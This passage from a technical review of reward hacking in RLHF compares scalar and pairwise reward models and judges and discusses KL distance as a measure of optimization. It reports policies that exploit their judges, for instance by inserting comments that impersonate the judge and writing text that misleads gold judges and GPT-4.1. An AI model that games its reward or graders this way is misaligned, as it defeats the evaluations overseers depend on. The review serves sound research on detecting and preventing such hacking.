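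Umer and colleagues also prove that their method rejects a policy that exploits one dimension if its weighted losses on the other dimensions are larger than its weighted gain on that one. Suppose an answer gains 1.5 on verbosity, one of three equally weighted dimensions. If it loses 1 on each of the other two, its total is −0.5 and training discourages it, but if it loses only 0.5 on each, its total is +0.5 and training encourages it. Because the final advantage is still a single number, separate dimensions reduce the reward from this kind of hacking but don't rule it out.

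The team added a drift monitor for cases where the condition fails. It measures each dimension's share of the variation among answers and uses KL divergence to compare these shares with those at the start of training. If three equal shares shifted to 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.46, above the default threshold of 0.2. The monitor would then reduce the weight of the dominant dimension and strengthen the KL penalty until the shares recovered.

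Without the monitor, win rates eventually fell during extended training, as they did with scalar rewards. For the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the monitor raised the win rate by 0.6 percentage points after one pass through the prompts, 3.7 after three and 8.7 after five. With the monitor on, the win rate stayed within about half a point of its peak through the fifth pass. The win rates, tracked over the course of training, come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is an outside grader but not a gold judge.

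It is less clear how the monitor helps. After three passes without it, the measured drift was 0.11 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.18 for the 2-billion-parameter one. Both are below the threshold at which the monitor should act, yet turning it on raised the win rate by almost 4 points for both. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier in training and then fallen. The monitor also changes the dimension weights and the KL penalty together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a scalar reward model would have gained from a stronger penalty alone.

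## The view that pairwise models are easier to exploit

A pairwise model can represent a cycle of preferences because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score. Formenti and colleagues argue that, because of this freedom, a pairwise model may need more labels to learn preferences that do follow a score, which leaves larger errors for a policy to exploit. They support this with a toy example and describe the argument as heuristic.

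### How scores pool information

The example has one prompt with K possible answers. People compare every pair of answers and give each pair n labels. Each answer i has a true score r_i between −1/4 and 1/4, the scores sum to 0, and

P(i beats j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j

This formula is simpler than the Bradley–Terry model, but the probability again depends only on the gap between two scores.

A pairwise estimator learns each pair alone. If answer i won 60 of its 100 comparisons with j, the estimate is 0.6, and no other comparison affects it. A scalar estimator first gives each answer a score, using W_ij for the share of comparisons that i won against j:

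r̂_i = (1/K) · Σ_{j≠i} (W_ij − 1/2)

The scalar model estimates the probability that answer i is preferred to answer j as 1/2 + r̂_i − r̂_j, where r̂_i and r̂_j are the answers' estimated scores, so every comparison involving i or j contributes. With 100 answers and 100 labels per pair, the scalar estimate uses 19,700 labels, while the pairwise estimate uses only the 100 for that pair.

Formenti and colleagues bound the worst error over all pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n labels misses its true value by a given amount. Adding up these chances over all M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives a bound for the pairwise estimator. The scalar bound applies the same steps to the K scores, then allows for errors in both scores of a pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst errors are at most:

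Pairwise: √(log(2M/δ) / (2n))

Scalar: √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²))

The pairwise bound is larger by a factor of order √K. For K = 100 answers, the factor is about 6 rather than 10 because of the constants in the formulas. The table uses n = 100 and δ = 0.05.

| Answers | Pairs | Pairwise bound | Scalar bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
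| 100 | 4,950 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.1 |

A larger upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is larger, but in this example we can calculate the typical errors. If all preferences are close to even, the standard error is 0.5/√n for the pairwise estimate and √(2/K) times that for the scalar estimate. With K = 100 answers, the pairwise error is about seven times as large, so pooling does help here.

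### What the example leaves out

The advantage depends on the true preferences following a score. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The scalar estimator gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels it gets. The pairwise estimator approaches the correct 70% as the number of labels grows.

The example also ignores that a pairwise network uses the same parameters for every pair, so a label on one pair changes its predictions for others. An estimator that learned each pair separately would have no information about an answer missing from its data. When Ye and colleagues trained scalar and pairwise models from the same language model on the same data, the two were almost equally accurate, which suggests that real networks lose much less than the example implies. Preference datasets also tend to have few answers per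 prompt, and with four answers the two bounds differ by only 20%.

The extra errors do the most damage when an answer's reward depends on one or a few comparisons. A reward that averaged the pairwise estimates over all K answers would rank the answers exactly as the scalar estimator does, because the scalar estimate r̂_i is answer i's average win rate against all the others, rescaled.

### Policies trained to find errors

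Formenti and colleagues tested whether policies can learn to find the errors of pairwise models. They aimed to collect difficult comparisons for people to label, so that developers can improve the judge. They trained no scalar reward model, so their experiments don't test the √K argument.

They trained five pairwise models from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 10,000 comparisons from different prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger language model, was the gold judge and labelled the data. Each pairwise model matched its labels on 74% to 75% of held-out comparisons.

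Two policies then played a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader wrote an answer, and the Follower read it and wrote an alternative. Each of the five models estimated the probability that the Leader's answer was better. Training rewarded the Follower for increasing the variance of these five probabilities and the Leader for reducing it, with a KL penalty on both.

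Training used variance as a proxy for error because it did not use the gold judge. The proxy was moderately good. On held-out comparisons, the average of the five models was wrong on 8% of the tenth with the lowest variance and 40.6% of the tenth with the highest.

After 500 training steps, the team compared the trained policies with the starting ones on new prompts. They counted disagreement as high if it would have ranked in the top tenth of the starting policies' comparisons.

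| Measure | Starting policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement, and the models' average is wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, where the gold judge has a clear preference | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| The models' average is wrong, at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that had high disagreement and were wrong, but the total error rate fell by almost half. Errors may have fallen because the Leader's and Follower's answers came to differ more clearly in quality, which would make most comparisons easier. High disagreement also became a weaker sign of error. About 44% of high-disagreement comparisons were wrong before training, compared with 30% after.

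These results show that policies can find comparisons on which a pairwise model is uncertain, but this isn't overoptimization in the usual sense, because neither policy was optimized to produce responses the models prefer.

In a smaller experiment closer to the usual setting, the team used the method of Munos and colleagues to train a policy to win comparisons under one of the five models. The gold judge preferred the Leader's answers to this policy's in 54.9% of comparisons, although the Leader had received no reward for winning. Formenti and colleagues did not compare either policy with the starting model in this test, so the policy trained to win may have exploited its judge or may have learned little in its 63 training steps.

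The team also trained a Follower against a fixed Leader and tested both Followers on IFEval, a benchmark that checks explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required phrase. The Follower with the fixed Leader met all the requirements in 28.3% of prompts, compared with 35.1% for the Follower whose Leader was also learning. Formenti and colleagues suggest that a fixed Leader lets the Follower exploit weaknesses specific to that Leader's answers.

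### A pairwise reward for mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The problems have known answers, which the team used to measure the policy's accuracy but not to train it.

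In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the fraction of repeated judgments that favoured the solution. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1. The other received 0. The team hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one.

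The pairwise policy hacked the judge faster than the baseline did, and Kenton and colleagues judged the technique worse. They used seven votes in this comparison instead of their usual eight so that both versions involved the same number of judgments, which means extra judging can't explain the difference. They conclude that the pairwise reward trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that those preferences depended on factors other than correctness.

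The baseline was itself easy to hack. In the main runs, its policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Nearly all of its solutions contained such comments by 60% of the way through training, while the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The pairwise version may have done even worse because the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose 65% of solutions are correct, and the judge compares two at random. Both will be correct or both wrong in about 55% of pairs. The share is probably higher in practice, because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In all these pairs, the judge gives one solution a 1 and the other a 0 for reasons other than whether the final answer is correct, such as a confident style. A judge that reads one solution at a time can accept both or reject both.

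The experiment therefore changed the question as well as the number of solutions the judge read. Unlike "Which solution is better?", "Is this answer correct?" sets a fixed standard. This could explain why the result differs from that of Jia and colleagues, who found less padding with a pairwise judge in creative writing, where answers have no such standard.

The result also doesn't test the √K argument, because both versions used the same general-purpose language model as the judge, rather than a scalar model and a pairwise model trained on the same comparisons. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They trained and measured accuracy on the full set of problems, with no validation set, and did not examine the pairwise policy's solutions in detail. The finding is good reason to doubt that comparisons prevent hacking in general, but weak evidence about dedicated pairwise preference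 models.

### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge that compares two answers can also change its verdict when the answers swap places. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with three openly available vision-language models by having each one compare pairs of edited images in both orders.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Verdict changed | Accuracy when the verdict stayed the same |
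|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the others. When swapping the order changes a verdict, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on that pair averages 50%. That is why Qwen3.5-9B could have almost the same accuracy in both orders while changing most of its verdicts. A judge that chose at random would change about half its verdicts, so position must have influenced this model's choices.

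Bai and colleagues warn that judgments that depend on the order of the images could give contradictory rewards for the same pair, but they did not train a policy on them. If the order is random and the judge simply favours the first image, each image gains equally often, so the bias only adds noise. A bias that also depends on content is more dangerous. If a judge favours the first answer only when it is long, long answers gain on average, and a policy can learn to write them. Online training did exploit the order bias of Tang and colleagues' proxy.

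Running the judge in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes the contradiction, but it doubles the number of judgments. Formenti and colleagues avoided the problem by using a version of the general preference model, whose formula gives the same verdict in either order. Order dependence is therefore a flaw of many pairwise judges, but it isn't inherent in comparing answers.

### Pairwise losses for scalar models

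*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two losses for training scalar models, which score one answer at a time, so its results do not contradict the view that pairwise models are easier to exploit. The training data it studies already include a numerical reward for each answer. A pointwise loss trains a model to predict each reward. The pairwise loss in the paper trains a model to predict the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

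They assume that the observed reward has the form

reward = f(x, y) + b(x) + noise

Here f depends on the prompt x and the answer y, while b depends only on the prompt. Suppose a grader gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question 2 and 3. A model trained with a pointwise loss must also fit the gap of 6 between the questions. The pairwise loss uses only the difference of 1 within each question, which is all a policy needs to choose between answers.

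Subtracting the rewards removes any error from b, but it also discards information about the rewards' absolute level. Lee and colleagues show that neither loss is always better for models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. The pairwise loss helps when b is large and hard for the model to represent, while the pointwise loss can do better when b is small and the data contain few informative differences between answers to the same prompt.

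They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained simple scorers on the model's internal representations, using rewards from three existing reward models. On new prompts, they measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best answer. With at least 64 labelled answers per training prompt, the pairwise loss gave lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%.

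Lee and colleagues trained scalar models with a pairwise loss, and these models keep the pooling advantage from the √K argument. The results are therefore evidence for comparing answers during training, but not for using a model that reads two answers together.

Pairwise losses can also distort scores. Bai and colleagues trained a judge that writes an assessment of one image and then scores it. When they used the Bradley–Terry formula to reward the judge for scoring preferred images higher, its scores moved towards the ends of the scale, because a wider gap always earned more reward. They switched to a reward that stops increasing once an image's score is far enough from the average score of its rival. With this reward, the judge's accuracy on one image-editing benchmark rose from 53.0% to 58.2%, and it still scored each image alone.

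### Accuracy before and after optimization

Defenders of pairwise models can reply that these models often predict preferences better than scalar models do. In *ReinDriveGen*, a project on generated driving scenes, a pairwise model was right on 95% of held-out comparisons and a scalar model on 91%. The general preference model also beat a Bradley–Terry model on a standard benchmark. If pairwise models made larger errors in practice, we might expect them to do worse on these tests.

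But held-out accuracy measures how often the judge is right on ordinary pairs, while optimization searches for pairs the judge gets wrong. Suppose a policy can write 64 answers that are worse than a good reference answer, and the judge's errors are independent across comparisons. A judge with 95% accuracy has a 96% chance of preferring at least one of the worse answers to the reference. With 91% accuracy, the chance is 99.8%. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why a modest gain in accuracy may offer little protection against a wide search.

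Training also changes the pairs that the judge compares, and Tang and colleagues' pairwise proxy became less accurate as the pairs changed. A pairwise model could start out more accurate than a scalar model but lose accuracy faster, or it could stay more accurate throughout. Measuring both models' accuracy on new answers during training would show which happens.

Formenti and colleagues considered a measure that works on held-out pairs but would fail under optimization. Instead of using variance, they would flag a comparison as a likely error when the five models' average probability was close to 50%. This worked better than variance on held-out pairs, where the models were wrong on 47.5% of the tenth ranked most uncertain, compared with 40.6% for variance. But a Follower rewarded for this kind of uncertainty could copy the Leader's answer. All five models would then return exactly 50%, the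 highest possible uncertainty, without revealing any error. The held-out test could not have exposed this strategy, because the team had removed duplicate answers from the data.

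## Does the comparison format matter, or the quality of the judge?

With perfect judges, the format would make no difference to training. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an ideal pairwise model recovers the gap between two answers' true rewards, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that GRPO needs only these gaps. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 6, for a mean of 3. GRPO starts from each reward minus the mean, which is 3 for the best answer. The pairwise model puts that answer 5 and 4 ahead of the other two and 0 ahead of itself, which also averages 3.

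The scoring and pairwise formats can differ only if preferences don't follow a score, if the learned judges make errors, or if training discards the size of the gaps between scores, as it does when it counts only wins. Errors depend on a judge's quality as well as its format. Liu and colleagues provide the most evidence on which matters more, because they trained both kinds of judge on labels from one gold judge and varied the trained judges' quality.

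### One gold judge for both formats

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues used it to label answers from a public preference dataset. It scored individual answers to create about 164,000 training examples for the scoring judges, and picked the better of two answers to create training examples for the pairwise judges.

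The team fine-tuned all the judges from Qwen3 language models and made two kinds. Non-reasoning judges give a verdict immediately, while reasoning judges write an analysis first. The reasoning judges learned first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then by reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with its verdicts.

The team then trained policies with GRPO on about 117,000 other prompts, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. The experiments with scoring judges used three starting policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, but those with pairwise judges used only one, Llama-3.1-8B.

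### Larger scoring judges delayed the decline

All the non-reasoning scoring judges, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. With larger judges, however, the gold score generally peaked later and higher, as Gao and colleagues had found for scalar proxies.

Liu and colleagues also tried to restrain the Llama policy with a KL penalty, using their 14-billion-parameter judge. They compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight. They tested only one judge and one policy, and a much heavier penalty might stop the decline in gold scores by keeping the policy from changing much.

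Giving the same judge more guidance didn't stop policies from hacking it either. The gold judge wrote grading criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used them both in its own training and when training the policies. Its agreement with the gold judge rose slightly.

### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the result

By contrast, policies trained against the distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge and finished with high scores.

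| Training judge | Parameters | Agreement with the gold judge | Result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, no reasoning | 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Scoring, no reasoning, with criteria | 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Scoring, reasoning without distillation | 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Scoring, distilled reasoning | 4B | 85.9 | High scores |
| Scoring, distilled reasoning | 8B | 89.3 | High scores |
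| Pairwise, no reasoning | 8B | 90.0% | Reward hacking |
| Pairwise, distilled reasoning | 8B | 94.8% | High scores |

For scoring judges, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For pairwise judges, agreement is the share of verdicts that match the gold judge's, so the two measures aren't comparable.

Among the scoring judges, agreement with the gold judge poorly predicts what happens in training. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained without distillation agreed with the gold judge almost equally, yet the gold scores of the policies trained with them moved in opposite directions. The 14-billion-parameter judge with criteria agreed with the gold judge more than either and still led to reward hacking.

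Having the judge write out its reasoning wasn't enough by itself. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, produced only limited gains under the gold judge. With a distilled reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher and then declined more mildly than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from gold-judge reasoning of different lengths. The judge that produced about 43 tokens per verdict led to more severe hacking than the one that produced about 200. The one that produced about 980 led to the best gold scores on average.

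### The same split among pairwise judges

The pairwise judges followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter judge matched 90.0% of the gold judge's choices, and the policy trained against it learned severe reward hacking. With reasoning, the judge matched 94.8%, and the policy trained against it reached high gold scores.

Together, the scoring and pairwise runs cover four combinations of format and judge type, with the same judge size and starting policy. In both formats, the non-reasoning judge led to hacking and the distilled reasoning judge led to high gold scores. This is evidence against a large effect of format, and it fits the view that policies overoptimize against pairwise and scalar judges in much the same way.

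The comparison can't rule out a moderate effect of format. The gold curves for the two formats use different scales, so the heights of their peaks aren't comparable. The curves are plotted against training steps rather than KL distance, so two policies at the same step may have moved different distances from their starting point. The pairwise judges were tested with only one starting policy, so the pattern might also be specific to Llama. Pairwise training took roughly six times as long, which kept the team from running larger pairwise experiments.

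### When the gold judge fails too

The policies had learned to write text that misled the gold judge, so its high scores don't show that the answers were good. Liu and colleagues found that this text also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark. The gold judge's scores stayed high when the team rewrote its instructions several times.

A gold curve that keeps rising may therefore reflect real improvement or a weakness both judges share. A falling gold curve is easier to interpret because it shows the gold judge penalizes something the training judge rewards.

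Liu's team concluded that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential to training an effective judge, but distilling that reasoning into the judge may have hidden overoptimization instead of preventing it. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also imitates some of its mistakes, so a policy that exploits one will tend to exploit the other. The judges trained without distillation had less in common with the gold judge, and the gold judge's scores fell when policies exploited those judges. Shared training can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4.1 had no part in training the policies.

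Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the team took as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. An experiment stopped at step 600 would have shown only slow progress.

### The Arena-Hard-V2 results

Arena-Hard-V2, the separate benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. It has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software and mathematics. The main scores are adjusted for style.

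| Judge used to train the Llama policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, reasoning, 8B | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Scoring, reasoning, 4B | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |

On creative writing, the adjusted scores differ by less than their margins of error. On hard prompts, the policy trained with the pairwise judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, leads by 47 points. Its score of 86.2 almost matches that of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, while a conventionally fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 8.2 on the same prompts. The policy's answers therefore almost certainly misled the grader, and its lead should not be read as an advantage in quality.

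The pairwise policy's lead doesn't isolate the effect of format either. The pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the scoring judge had 4 billion. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with an 8-billion-parameter scoring judge, but they don't report its benchmark result. The benchmark also favours the pairwise policy because its grader compares two answers, as that policy's judge did in training. Text that wins comparisons in training is more likely to win them here than text that scores well when judged alone. At most, the result suggests that a policy trained on comparisons may learn to mislead other comparing judges especially well.

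### Judge quality with the format held fixed

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) held the format fixed and varied the judge. The study used grade-school math problems with known answers, so its measure of true quality can't fail the way a gold judge can. Each judge read one solution at a time and estimated whether its final answer was correct, without seeing the known answer. Wang used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 combinations.

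Before training, Wang set a threshold for each judge at which it accepted 80% of the correct solutions, then tracked the share of wrong solutions that passed. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, that share rose from 16% to 47%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, it rose from 45% to 99%, and the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%.

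Better judges were generally harder to fool. Wang measured quality as AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and how deeply the policy eventually fooled the judge was −0.69. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the correlation is fairly clearly negative, but its strength is uncertain.

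None of the judges produced a clear gain in accuracy at any point. Wang therefore doesn't call the result overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, which requires an initial improvement. To check whether improvement was possible, Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the correct reward.

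The study also tests whether hacking depends instead on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Kenton and colleagues expect hacking to worsen when the judge is weaker than the policy. In one planned comparison, Wang paired a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller policy faced the wider gap, but it passed the halfway mark in fooling its judge about 3.5 times sooner. This supports the view that the judge itself matters, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

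Size is a rough guide to quality only within one family of models. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, were used with the same policy. Their final error rates were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, on a scale where 0 is the starting error rate and 1 means accepting every wrong solution. AUC is also an incomplete guide. Two judges had AUCs of about 0.70 with the same policy, yet one ended at 0.98 and the other at 0.80.

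### Where to measure a judge's quality

Liu's results seem to conflict with Wang's, since agreement predicted little in Liu's study but AUC was somewhat predictive in Wang's. This may be partly because Wang's judges varied more, with AUCs from 0.68, not far above guessing, to 0.89, while most of Liu's fine-tuned judges had similar scores. Wang also measured AUC on solutions from the policies about to be trained, whereas Liu's team measured agreement on answers from an existing dataset.

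An experiment by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, supports the view that the quality of the judge matters. They trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge on answers from different models, then used each to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. All three judges became more accurate on answers like those they had learned from. Only the judge trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy's average score across five mathematics competitions, from 41.9% with the original judge to 43.4%. With the other two judges, the policy averaged 41.1% and 40.4%.

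In another example from the same study, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters led a public ranking of reward models, but training against it raised the policy's average only from 35.2% to 36.0%. Training against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the same model as the starting policy, raised it to 38.8%. Both judged one solution at a time, so the comparison format can't explain the difference.

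### A different format or more judgments?

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the closest available test of format alone. They used Qwen3-1.7B as both the starting policy and the judge, and changed only how the judge assessed the eight answers in each group. The judge wrote its reasoning in every version. In the pairwise versions, it scored both answers in a pair from 0 to 10, and each answer's reward was the average of its scores.

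| How the judge assessed an answer | Judgments per answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard-V2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Alone | 1 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Beside one randomly chosen answer | 2 for most answers | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Beside every other answer in turn | 14 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

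Comparing every pair gave the best result in all three columns, but it also gave each answer 14 judgments instead of one, and averaging many judgments reduces random error in any format. Comparing each answer with one randomly chosen partner helps separate the two effects because it changes the format while adding few judgments. This gained about one point over scoring each answer alone on AlpacaEval and hard prompts, and comparing every pair added another two or three. On those measures, most of the improvement came with the extra judgments. On creative writing, more of it came with the change of format, though the margins of error there are larger than the differences between neighbouring rows.

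The version with one partner may understate what comparisons can do because, as Bai and colleagues point out, rewards from a few comparisons depend on which partners the answers happen to get. The study lacks a control run in which the judge scores each answer alone 14 times and averages the results. It also has no gold judge and reports only final policies, so it shows which version gave a better policy at the end of training but not which would overoptimize first.

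### An experiment that would isolate the format

None of these studies varies the format alone and follows true quality throughout training. An experiment that did so would need to control the following:

- **The judges.** Both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs of answers, with only the gold judge's choice of winner as the label. Liu's scoring judges learned from scores between 0 and 9, which contain more information than a choice.
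- **The loss.** Both learn by predicting the winner. Earlier tests that compared training on pairs with training on individual values gave mixed results, as Lee and colleagues note, so a change of loss could be mistaken for an effect of format.
- **The reward.** Both judges' verdicts become win rates within the group. An extra run that uses the scalar scores directly would measure the effect of that conversion.
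- **The policy.** The starting policy, prompts, optimizer and number of steps are the same, with several random seeds and more than one starting policy.
- **The grading.** One gold judge grades every checkpoint in the same way against the same opponent, and the experimenter records KL distance as well as steps.

The simplest version would use judges that don't write out their reasoning. Distilled reasoning is hard to match across formats because a gold judge writes different things about one answer than about two.

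Compute is also hard to match because, as *RewardAnything* (2025) notes, the amount needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of answers. The experimenter could report results at both equal training steps and equal compute, since a developer with a fixed budget could use the compute saved by scoring answers individually to run a larger judge.

Even with identical training, one judge may be more accurate than the other. The format may be the cause, so forcing them to be equally accurate could remove part of the effect under study. It is more informative to train each kind of judge on several amounts of data, measure its accuracy on the policy's current answers, and plot the highest gold score against that accuracy. Accuracy explains the difference if the points for both formats fall on one line, while two separate lines would show that format has an effect of its own.

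Finally, people who have not seen the gold judge's verdicts need to compare answers from the start of training, the gold peak and the end. About 200 comparisons between two checkpoints would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%. A failure as severe as the one in Liu's experiment would take far fewer comparisons to detect, since the team found the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 answers it inspected. If people prefer the earlier checkpoint while the gold score is still rising, the gold curve cannot show which format overoptimizes less.

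## Can KL distance put different methods on one scale, and does limiting it help?

Most of the curves described so far plot quality against KL distance. Comparing them assumes that a KL distance of 10 nats represents the same amount of optimization in every experiment. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar change in scores. They concluded that KL distance gives consistent trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

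Gao's team suggests that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL distance from that policy grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### Two policies at the same distance

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers open with a polite phrase and, independently, 1% cite an invented source. The gold judge scores answers that cite an invented source 0 and all others 1. The proxy wrongly scores answers that cite an invented source 2 and all others 1. The polite phrase affects neither score.

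| Policy | Polite phrase | Invented source | KL distance (nats) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 1% | 0 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Polite policy | 100% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Inventing policy | 50% | 28% | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.72 |

Both trained policies have moved 0.69 nats. The polite policy is as good as the reference policy, while the inventing policy has lost more than a quarter of its quality.

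A proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses a rule that separates these cases. The KL distance between two policies is the sum of two parts:

- the KL distance between their distributions of proxy scores;
- the average KL distance among answers that have the same proxy score.

The inventing policy's distance comes entirely from the change in proxy scores, and the polite policy's comes entirely from changes among answers with equal scores. Best-of-n selects on the score alone, so, ties aside, none of its distance comes from changes that don't affect the proxy score. This makes it very efficient: if scores are normally distributed, a policy that moves 5.9 nats can raise its average score by at most 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 at that distance. Reinforcement learning can also change wording or format in ways that the proxy doesn't reward, which may explain part of its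 extra distance.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Proxy score is a less useful axis for comparing scalar and pairwise judges, because their outputs have different units.

### Sampling error and reference policies

For methods other than best-of-n, experimenters estimate KL distance by averaging log(π/π_ref) over sampled answers. For a language model, this logarithm is a sum over the tokens in an answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training code often applies the KL penalty token by token as well.

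KL distance therefore tends to grow with answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, a policy that writes 200-token answers has a distance of 10 nats, and one that writes 400-token answers has a distance of 20. Some papers report the average per token instead of the sum, so their figures can be hundreds of times smaller.

The precision of the KL estimate depends on how much the log-ratios vary between answers. If they are normally distributed with mean K, their variance must be 2K, because the average of π_ref/π over the policy's answers equals 1. At 50 nats, the standard deviation is therefore 10 nats per answer. The standard error is about 0.6 nats with 256 answers and 1.8 with 32, the sample sizes Tang and colleagues used. Differences between prompts add to the error.

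Rare answers can make the estimate much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a search for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. It then considers a policy that gives the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves like the chat model Llama 2. The sequence is so improbable under Llama 2 that this small change creates a KL distance of 13.35 nats. A sample of 32 answers would miss the sequence 72% of the time and put the distance near zero. If the sequence appeared once in the sample, the estimate would be about 42 nats.

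KL distance also depends on the reference policy. If one reference policy makes the trained policy's typical answer 1,000 times as likely as another does, the KL distance from the first is about 6.9 nats smaller. A policy that starts from a well-tuned model can therefore have a much smaller KL distance than another policy that gives the same answers.

Resetting the reference policy during training also makes the measured KL understate how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In their analysis of repeated training rounds, Gao and colleagues assume that √KL adds up from one round to the next. Under that assumption, four rounds of 1 nat each leave the policy 16 nats from where it began.

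KL distance is most useful for comparing policies that share a reference policy and a training method. It can be informative in those cases. For example, six offline losses all performed best at about the same distance. A study comparing scalar and pairwise judges should also report answer length and the number of answers used for each estimate.

### Stopping earlier or reaching a better curve

A KL penalty could help by stopping the policy before quality falls, or by leading it to better answers at the same KL distance. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a penalty that stops the policy at the peak, at 55 nats, avoids the fall, but the gold gain can exceed its peak of 1.48 only if the penalty changes the curve.

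Gao and colleagues tested whether penalizing KL distance helps, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Across several penalty strengths, they found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which had the same effect as stopping training early.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance. This makes sense, because the penalty discourages policy changes that the proxy doesn't reward. But the gold score at that distance stayed the same, so the gap between the two scores widened. The team cautions that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

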